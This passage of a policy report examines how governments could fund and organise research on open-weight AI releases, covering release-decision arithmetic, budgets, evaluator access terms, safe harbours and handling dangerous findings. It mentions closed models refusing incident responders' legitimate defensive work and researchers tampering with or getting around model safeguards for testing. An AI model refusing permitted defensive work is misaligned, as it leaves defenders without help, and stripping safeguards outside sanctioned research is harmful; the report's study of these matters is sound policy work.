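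In the illustration, suppose other releases mean that restriction removes only a fifth of both the harm and the benefit. Restricting a model is then worth +8 in the low-risk case and −32 in the high-risk case. Allowing the release is still worth 2.5 on average, and restricting it is now worth 2. With perfect information, the government would get 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 32 = 3.7 on average, so the gain from that information falls from 6 to 1.2. The gains from the imperfect tests also fall by four-fifths. The threshold stays at 20%, because restriction prevents a fifth as much harm and removes a fifth as much benefit as before.

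Research could also estimate the fraction that a restriction can remove. It is probably larger if several governments act together, and foreign developers don't always publish their weights. Alibaba, for example, kept Qwen4-Max closed. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the lawyer Joe Khawam argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. But Just Security expects controls to buy time at best once open releases have spread an innovation around the world.

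The effect of a restriction also depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a well-funded attacker may be able to steal a model's weights, use a foreign model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small organisation defending itself often can't. A restriction could therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it targets. It could still stop opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

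Commey built a model of four policies and ran it on 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, keeping the AI model behind a controlled service in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the controlled service's share to 32.3%, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7%.

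The results are more useful for showing which facts matter. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed at which skilled attackers found substitutes made less difference, moving the share from 25.3% to 12.9%. A good estimate of how many people would misuse a model only because it was free to download could therefore do more to settle a release decision than a more precise estimate of that speed. Commey lists this number among six quantities that nobody has measured. The others include how long defenders take to turn access into working protection and how often closed models' safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

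### Decisions that stay open

Even a government that can't stop a release has to decide when to strengthen its defences. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stronger defences cost 3 units and would cut the harm of a high-risk release from 40 to 15. With a 15% chance of high risk, they would prevent 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 units of harm on average, a net benefit of 0.75, so they are barely worth buying. If the government knew whether the risk was high, it would strengthen its defences only when needed, raising the average net benefit to 0.15 × (25 − 3) = 3.3. The information is therefore worth 2.55 units, about twice its value for a release decision that foreign models have largely undercut.

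The timing matters as much as the choice. Commey gives the probability that a private head start lets defenders deploy protection before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's baseline, which is also illustrative, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95). A two-week head start, such as the one Z.ai gave its partners with GLM-5.3, would succeed about 9% of the time, and a four-month head start about half the time. With much slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and much faster attackers (λ = 4), even a full year would succeed only 11% of the time.

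A government could learn more from measuring how fast hospitals and water companies install fixes than from another capability test. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a theoretical study of release decisions, suggests that a new model's lead over what attackers already have matters more than its absolute capability. Evaluators should therefore watch for sudden jumps in capability as well as for fixed danger levels.

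Governments also have to decide how to treat foreign models that are already public. The White House described its policy on open-weight models as "strong support" in a statement (HuffPost, *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*), but officials have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models (NDTV, *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*). Evidence on whether Chinese models write less secure code, for example, could inform that decision even though nobody can withdraw the models.

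Officials also need to decide what incident responders should do when a closed model refuses to help, as happened to Hugging Face. Commey suggests either keeping a vetted model on the responders' own machines or asking providers for an emergency mode for identified users. Data on how often refusals delay real investigations would help officials choose.

### Does asking for evidence delay action?

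The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, governments can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait and intervene too late.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that calls for more evidence often serve to delay action. They compare recent statements about AI with those of doubters in earlier debates on tobacco and climate change. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also object that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors.

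The history is good reason to suspect an open-ended call for research, especially from a company that benefits from delay. But it doesn't show that the people who want evidence about AI are wrong. Casper and his co-authors themselves distinguish rules on what developers may do from rules on how they do it. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, such as a ban on publishing certain weights. It is also a reason to adopt rules on how they work now, including duties to register models, obtain outside risk assessments and report incidents, because these produce the missing evidence.

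This answers most of the objection, but such rules can still favour closed models. Casper and his co-authors' list includes regular reports on how people use a model after release. A company running its own service can write these easily, but the developer of a downloaded model mostly can't. A fair rule would instead require open-weight developers to do more testing before release.

Scott Alexander takes nearly the opposite view in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He would let open releases continue until a first small disaster, because he expects governments to act quickly after one. He argues that AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first attack should be small. But he acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no warning. If serious attempts came once every two years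 on average and AI took one year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of no attempt during that year would be about 61% (e^−0.5). A ban after the first disaster would also leave every earlier model in circulation.

In 2024, NTIA raised the opposite objection, that acting early keeps researchers from collecting the evidence that would show whether officials were right to act. More evidence is probably lost about benefits than about harms, because a laboratory can test a withheld model for dangerous abilities but can't discover the uses that thousands of outside programmers would have found.

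Governments can reduce this loss of evidence by letting outside researchers use the withheld model and by studying similar models that are already public. They can also give restrictions an expiry date, because restrictions can be hard to lift once companies depend on them. Some evidence would still be lost.

Good evidence may also fail to change a decision that officials have already made. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on American AI policy. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The paper also cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may have good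 reasons to reject a comment, but outsiders can't easily tell whether any evidence would have persuaded it.

Officials could make this easier to judge by writing down, before a study starts, which results would change their decision. Commey similarly recommends that whoever approves a release record in advance what should prompt a review of the decision, such as new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, or a failure to deliver promised protections.

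## How could public money pay for this research, and what would it cost?

Three years of model tests, human trials, training experiments and studies of what happens after release would cost very roughly $86 million. That is about $29 million a year, less than 1% of what the US government spends on AI research outside defence. Most of the money would go on staff, trial participants, and training a few large models from scratch, with only a small part going on running tests on models.

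### What governments spend now

The US government spent an estimated $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, based on the agency figures in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), excluding the Department of War. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* gives the same total and compares it with the $16 billion a national commission had recommended for that year. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is about 86 times the federal figure, although private investment pays for much besides research.

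The National Science and Technology Council divides federal computing research into 12 areas, such as AI, robotics and cybersecurity, but none is devoted to AI safety or openness. Work on making AI secure and controllable belongs to the AI area, and the published tables don't list it separately. The description of that area mentions open-weight models as a resource that agencies are making more widely available, along with datasets and test facilities. The official figures therefore don't show how much, if anything, the government spends on studying whether open release does more good than harm.

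They don't show the share that goes to safety either, but the budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre, gives some idea. It is about $10 million a year, or 0.3% of spending on non-defence AI research. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, spent an estimated $55.5 million on AI in fiscal 2025, or 1.7% of the same total. The share for safety must be higher than CAISI's, because the National Science Foundation (NSF) and others fund some safety work at universities.

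Britain spends far more on testing relative to its spending on AI research. UKRI, its main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, an average of £400 million a year, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. AISI's core budget of £60 million a year is 15% of that average. But the official plans also list AISI's money as a single line, without showing how much goes to open-weight models.

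American funding may shrink. The administration requested about $2.2 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2026, a third less than the year before. NSF's share, counting AI work within its other computing programmes, would have fallen from $890 million to $517 million. Agencies usually end up spending more than was requested, according to the National Science and Technology Council, so these figures are a better guide to the administration's priorities than to actual spending.

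According to George Mason University, the fiscal 2027 budget request would cut NSF's funding by more than half, to $4 billion, and close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. Economists and criminologists who wanted to study the effects of open releases would lose an obvious place to apply for grants. Congress sets the final amounts, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* still includes money for NSF.

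Grants that Congress has already funded can also stall. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that at a July hearing, lawmakers asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. He said he wasn't aware of the details. He also promised $5 billion for AI in science, drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies. That money is for using AI to make discoveries, so a study of open release would probably not qualify.

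### Government institutes

A government can pay its own staff to do the research. AISI had £66 million in 2025/26, and the UK's science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 "to maintain current operations". That left little room for new kinds of work. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't give the period the money covers. If the money lasts until 2029/30, AISI's budget will rise by half.

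CAISI has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian account of an Associated Press report. It also has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking about the halt in August, but it can't have been complete then, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out in September. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

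Government institutes are the fastest way to get an answer because they already have the staff and hardware. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in 22 days. The institutes can also get closed models from developers with the filters switched off, which most university teams can't. But their budgets pay mainly for security testing, and a minister can redirect their staff or stop publication at short notice.

### Open grant calls

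The largest recent public call for AI safety research is AISI's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available, or about £450,000 per project. Governments, charities and companies contributed. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers.

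The scheme was fairly quick by the standards of research funding. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025, closed applications on 10 September and aimed to decide by mid-November. It announced the awards in February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch. Recipients get their money monthly in arrears, except in rare cases. A university can cover its costs until the money arrives, but a small non-profit may struggle to.

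Researchers also cannot count on open calls being repeated. AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect a second round in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. The call is also limited to risks from AI systems that act against their users' intentions, so it would not fund a study of how criminals use downloaded models.

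AISI has run smaller schemes that would suit the subject better. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, including misuse, according to the UK government. Another AISI grant scheme allows two to four weeks to assess the first application, about two weeks to write the full one, and up to four more for a decision. A project could start within about three months, soon enough to study a model while it is still among the leading ones.

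Canada joined the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research organisation that several Canadian governments support. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that each get computing resources and $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. None is about open release, but one, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, uses statistical methods for rare events to estimate very small failure rates in language models. Similar methods might help detect the small increases in risk that ordinary trials can't.

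In the United States, NSF is the natural funder for this research, and NTIA suggested using its National AI Research Institutes. The government requested $72.3 million for those institutes in fiscal 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). Most federal AI grants are much smaller than an institute's budget. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 grants made between 2013 and 2024, with a median of $304,000, enough to fund one experienced researcher for about a year.

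European researchers, including British ones, can apply to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which the UK pays to take part in. DSIT set aside £2.1 billion for EU programmes in 2026/27, although this also covers the Copernicus satellites. The current programme ends in 2027, and DSIT called the budget and scope of its successor uncertain, so Horizon is a risky basis for a long study that starts now.

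### Computing time and publicly funded models

Governments can also give researchers computing time. NAIRR does this in the United States, and the task force that designed it estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Computing is already one of the largest items in federal technology research, with about $1.9 billion for high-end facilities and applications in fiscal 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The 2026 request would have kept most of the Department of Energy's share but cut NSF's from $207 million to $40 million. That cut would probably have hurt university teams without links to a national laboratory the most.

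Britain has allocated £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms*, and AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Computing time is useful for tampering tests on large open-weight models, because universities often struggle to get hundreds of chips at once. But teams also need grants to pay the people who design the tests.

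AI companies sometimes contribute credits for their own models. Britain is spending £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, and TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have promised a further £200 million in credits. Credits could pay for testing closed models in comparisons with open ones. But researchers can spend them only on the donor's models, and the donor's filters stay on unless it agrees to remove them. The companies presumably value the credits at list price, which may be well above what the computing costs them.

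Another option is to fund a fully open model that everyone can study. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build such models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Researchers will be able to see the training data as well as the weights. The award does not cover research on whether releasing the models was wise. Nvidia also profits when open models spread, so an independent team would need other money for that research.

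### Prizes, levies and philanthropy

A prize pays only for a result, so it suits problems where success is easy to check. Britain has announced a £15 million prize for AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare, according to The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*. A similar prize could go to the first team whose safeguards survive a fixed amount of tampering by outside experts. Competitors would have to pay their own costs first, which favours rich laboratories. If the task proved impossible, nobody would win, even though showing this would be very useful to a regulator. Prizes would not help with human trials or crime statistics, which have no winning answer to reward.

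A levy would make developers pay for the research. Britain already uses a similar approach for gambling, with a statutory levy on operators that has helped fund research since April 2025. A levy of $29 million a year would equal about 0.01% of American private investment in AI in 2025.

Deciding whom to charge would be harder. A levy on revenue would fall mostly on companies that sell closed models, which would then be paying for research on their competitors' free ones. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and the American and British governments can't easily tax them. A government could instead charge the cloud companies that host large open models, since most users will rent access. That would raise the price of using open models a little, while people who run a model on their own machines would pay nothing. A levy would also need a new law, so it could not pay for anything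 soon.

Charities can move faster than governments and already spend heavily on AI safety. The largest, Coefficient Giving, granted roughly $400 million in the field in 2025, about forty times CAISI's budget. But donors choose their own topics and may lose interest before a long study finishes. Some, such as the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, also have a financial stake. A government could still share the cost with donors that have no holdings in AI companies, as the Alignment Project does with some of its backers.

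### The cost of testing models

Running tests is cheap. At the prices UK AISI published for its simulated attack on a company network, ten full-length runs cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A human expert who took 20 hours to complete the attack once would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

The short tasks cost little too. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Even at $15.17 per attempt, five attempts at all 70 tasks would cost about $5,300 per model.

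Suppose a programme tests 24 models a year, half of them new open-weight releases and the rest closed or older models for comparison. It runs each one ten times on ten simulated networks and five times on the 70 short tasks. At the Opus prices, this costs about $330,000 a year. Testing three more fields, such as biology, at the same cost each would bring the total to $1.3 million. Newer closed models may cost more to run, but prices would have to rise many times over before testing took up a large part of the budget.

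### The cost of training and tampering

Training a model costs much more than running one. A common rule of thumb for the computing bill is:

cost = 6 × N × D × c

The computing cost of a training run is about 6NDc, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text and c is the price of one arithmetic operation. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Assuming a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a million trillion operations cost about $1.74, though real prices vary.

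*Deep Ignorance* tampered with a model of 6.9 billion parameters by training it further on 300 million tokens. The formula puts the cost of this at about $22, in line with the "tens of dollars" that Casper and colleagues suggested. The same tampering on GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, would cost about $2,350. The actual cost could be higher because a model that size has to run across many chips, which wastes some of their capacity, or lower because many large models use only part of their weights for each token. At $2,350 each, trying 100 different modifications on each of 12 new releases a year would cost about $2.8 million.

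The experiment on filtering training data costs far more because it requires training new models in pairs. *Deep Ignorance* used about 80 tokens of text per parameter, and the table uses the same ratio for larger models.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | One model | A pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.56 trillion | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 30 billion | 2.4 trillion | $750,000 | $1.5 million |
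| 120 billion | 9.6 trillion | $12 million | $24 million |

Training cost rises with the square of model size, because a larger model needs more computing for each token and is also trained on more tokens. The largest pair therefore takes $24 million, or 94% of the money. A funder could first train the two smaller pairs for $1.6 million and measure how much of the knowledge removed by filtering comes back after tampering. If clearly more comes back at 30 billion parameters than at 7 billion, there is good reason to doubt that the method works at the frontier, and the $24 million might be better spent elsewhere. If the results look the same at both sizes, the largest pair is worth paying for.

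### The cost of human trials

Participants' pay alone makes human trials expensive. Paying the 153 people in the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would cost $612,000, assuming 20 hours a week at $25 an hour. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%.

A trial that compares a new open-weight model with an older one and with the internet alone needs three groups totaling 1,290 people. Paying them for eight weeks in a laboratory would cost $5.2 million, and supervisors, materials and laboratory space might double that to $10.3 million. Paying participants for 13 hours of computer-based tasks would cost only about $420,000, or $840,000 if other costs doubled the total again. Funders could afford a computer-based trial for many releases but a large laboratory trial only occasionally, even though laboratory work is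 closer to what an attacker would have to do.

No realistic budget would cover a trial large enough to detect very small effects. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 5.5%, researchers would need about 62,000 people. Paying them for eight weeks in a laboratory would cost $248 million for one trial of one model, about 7% of all American non-defence AI research spending in fiscal 2025. Funders who want to know whether many small increases add up will have to rely on cheaper tests against a fixed reference model, with an occasional large trial to check that those tests predict what people can do.

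### A three-year budget

Staff costs are hard to estimate from published figures. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is up to £660,000 for each of them, but that money also covers computing, grants and policy staff. The budget below assumes $300,000 a year for each of 30 people, including overheads. It also includes $2 million a year for studies after release, mostly for surveys and access to crime and company data.

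| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 24 models a year in four fields | 4.0 |
| Tampering tests | 12 models a year, 100 modifications each | 8.5 |
| Filtering experiment | Pairs of 7, 30 and 120 billion parameters | 25.6 |
| Laboratory trial | One trial with 1,290 people | 10.3 |
| Computer-based trials | Six trials with 1,290 people each | 5.0 |
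| Studies after release | Surveys and data | 6.0 |
| Staff | 30 people | 27.0 |
| Total | | 86.4 |

The total could easily be wrong by half in either direction. Doubling the price of computing would add about $38 million. Recruiting 1,290 people for a laboratory trial might be impossible however much money is available, since the largest such trial so far had 153 participants. Secure facilities for the most dangerous work would cost extra.

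The proportions are probably more reliable than the total. Capability testing takes less than 5% of the money, though it is the work governments do most. Without the largest pair of models, the programme would cost $62 million, and staff would account for 43% of that.

At current exchange rates, $86 million is about £65 million, a little over half of the extra money Britain has just promised AISI. The American government would find the programme harder to fit into existing budgets, because a year of it would cost nearly three times CAISI's allocation.

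### Matching the money to the work

Each funding method suits only some of these items, mainly because the awards differ so much in size. The laboratory trial alone would cost as much as 34 median-sized federal AI grants, and no university would combine that many grants to fund it.

| Way to pay | Example | Size | Speed | Work it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | AISI | £60 million a year before the new money | Weeks | Capability and tampering tests |
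| Small grants | AISI's Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 each | About three months for similar schemes | Attacks on other teams' safeguards; pilot trials |
| Larger grants | Alignment Project | £450,000 each on average | Nearly seven months | Studies after release |
| Award to build open models | Ai2 | $152 million | Years | Filtering experiment |
| Prize | UK policy prize | £15 million | Pays only on success | Safeguards that survive tampering |
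| Levy | UK gambling levy | Set by law | Slow to start, then steady | Permanent staff and large trials |

Large trials need to be commissioned rather than funded through a grant call. AISI paid RAND to run the hacking trial described by Aguirre and colleagues, and a government could commission a laboratory trial in the same way, with the design agreed in advance.

The filtering experiment would cost much less as an addition to a model that someone is building anyway. If a public project trained an ordinary model with 120 billion parameters, the funder would pay only for the filtered twin and save $12 million. This could work with projects like the Ai2 award and the Swiss national model. The request would have to come before training starts.

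## How could the research be kept independent, safe and fast enough?

A well-funded research programme does little good if someone can hold back its results, as seems to have happened to the first US government tests of DeepSeek-R1. Companies can also block research by refusing access to their models. Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, and others arrive too late to be useful.

### Results that ministers can hold back

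DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested the model within a week, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early February, before any of CAISI's findings were public. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, more than eight months after R1 came out.

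This account comes from one person, who wants the United States to restrict Chinese models and so has a reason to want more published tests of them. But the long gap before publication is consistent with the account. The author blames indecision and doesn't allege that anyone disliked a particular finding, so a rule that only forbids ministers to censor results would not have helped.

A fixed publication date would make it harder for ministers to delay results. Britain's Office for National Statistics announces in advance when it will publish its figures, and in 2017 it stopped giving ministers an early look at them. A testing institute could announce each test when it starts and publish a summary within, say, 30 days of finishing. A minister who wanted a delay would have to give reasons in public. The announcement matters as much as the deadline, because outsiders can't ask for a result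 they don't know exists. Ministers could still cut the institute's budget or replace its director, so some research probably needs to be done outside government.

### The Health Effects Institute

The best-known model for such a home is the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston, which has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it roughly equally. Each had reason to distrust research that the other paid for alone.

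HEI keeps its findings independent mainly by separating the people who pay for studies from the people who choose, carry out and judge them. Sponsors pay into a common budget and can suggest topics, but they don't pick the researchers or approve the reports. An independent board oversees the institute. One committee of scientists selects studies and follows their progress. Another committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the final reports and writes a commentary that HEI publishes alongside each one. HEI publishes results whether or not they suit its sponsors and doesn't recommend policies.

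These rules faced a hard test in the late 1990s, when industry groups disputed Harvard research linking fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The researchers would not release the underlying data because they had promised participants confidentiality, so HEI arranged for a separate team to reanalyse the data under the same promise. In 2000 that team confirmed the main results. Research on open-weight models needs something similar, since much of the best evidence is also confidential and both sides have money at stake. But the reanalysis took years and didn't end the political argument. In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting its use of studies whose data were not public.

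An AI version could get equal shares of its funding from the government, from companies that sell closed models, and from companies that profit from open ones, such as Nvidia. Any sponsor could still leave after an unwelcome result. Carmakers had a reason to stay, because US law made them responsible for the health effects of their emissions, but AI companies have no equivalent duty. Sponsors should therefore commit money for several years at a time, or a levy should replace voluntary payments.

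Current arrangements for outside testing are more improvised. METR is funded by donations but accepts free access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a financial interest in the industry's success.

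### Access to closed models

To measure what an open-weight release adds, researchers often have to test a closed model with its filters off, and only the developer can provide that version. Anthropic and OpenAI published terms for outside assessors in late 2026. The terms cover the companies' own safety work, not comparisons with open models, but they are the best guide to what a company will accept.

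Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access like an employee's. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

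OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements. METR's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's from quotations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

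| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
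| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None that amounts to a veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, for anything learned from staff | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

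Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce does have some protection, because it will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

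The freedom to publish was apparently in dispute until shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

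METR's work on Anthropic's pace of development, which began before the October terms, shows how redaction can remove the evidence behind a finding. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

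Comparing an open model with a closed one should need far fewer redactions. Researchers have to run the closed model without filters and publish its scores, but they don't have to reveal how the company trained it. UK AISI and CAISI had unfiltered access to closed models for their assessment of Kimi K3. Most university teams don't have such access, and because companies choose their outside assessors, a team that publishes an unflattering comparison may not get access again.

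To protect trade secrets, the companies have considered barring evaluators who work inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That may be reasonable for people who read source code, but it would be particularly harmful to studies of marginal risk, which usually need closed models from several companies. An arm's-length body could negotiate with all the companies at once and then decide which teams get access. The companies could object to a team on security grounds, but they would no longer choose who evaluates them.

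### Research safe harbours

Many researchers will never have an agreement with a developer. They use the same service as everyone else, and the developer may close their accounts or threaten legal action if they try to get around its safeguards. A research safe harbour is a promise not to do either to people who test a model in good faith.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises. A legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow the usual rules for reporting flaws responsibly, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. Companies worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so the proposal lets companies leave the vetting to universities or another trusted third party. Companies could also let researchers appeal account closures.

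Developers have moved some way towards the legal promise. OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to cover research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard promise for AI research that its customers can adopt. Protection is still patchy, including among large open-weight developers. Researchers who run a downloaded model don't need an account that the developer could close, so they mainly need the promise not to sue.

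Even a company that honours its safe harbour can't promise that a prosecutor will take the same view. Researchers with permission to get around a model's refusals still have to succeed in doing so, and their results partly measure that skill. Safe harbours are therefore a good way to find flaws that a company has missed, but a poor substitute for an unfiltered model when the aim is a fair comparison of ability.

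### Handling dangerous findings

Studies of modified open-weight models can produce material too dangerous to publish, such as the biology tasks in OpenAI's gpt-oss study or a list of unfixed software flaws. Tiered publication would give different readers access to different material, depending on what they need. Everyone could read the conclusion, the outline of the method, the number of participants and the margin of error. Approved researchers could use the test questions and the modified weights, but only inside a secure facility. Working instructions for an attack would go only to people who can help prevent it, such as the maintainers of a vulnerable program.

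Secure facilities already exist for other kinds of sensitive data. The Office for National Statistics lets accredited researchers analyse confidential records on its own systems, and its staff check all results before they can be taken out. The same kind of system would suit tampering evaluations, because another team could repeat the work without copying the weights. It would also suit crime records and companies' usage data, which many studies of harm after release would need.

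Small organisations will struggle to provide such security themselves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit, and that in May someone systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026). A university department running one risky experiment would have to set all this up from scratch.

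Deciding which results to withhold is harder than storing them. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board asked two journals to leave out key details of experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials tried to find a way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them, but couldn't find a workable one in time. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions in March 2012, and the journals published both papers in full. This is a reason to set up the review panel and the restricted tier before the first difficult result arrives.

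A standing panel of specialists in the relevant danger, with at least one member from the security services and others from outside government, would be better placed to decide what to withhold from publication than the developer, ministers or the researchers. A developer can describe an embarrassing result as a dangerous one, and ministers have a similar problem. The researchers know the work best, but they want to publish it. The panel should be able to delay details for a fixed period but not suppress a conclusion, and it should publish how often it uses that power. Researchers should also keep the right, which METR had at Anthropic, to say when a redaction affects what readers can check.

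Some publication delays make sense for closed models but not for open ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publishing their findings. With a closed model, the company can use that time to repair the service. If the weights are already public, the developer can't repair the copies, so a delay helps only if somebody else, such as a software maintainer, can use it to prepare. The panel should have to name that person or group before it grants a delay.

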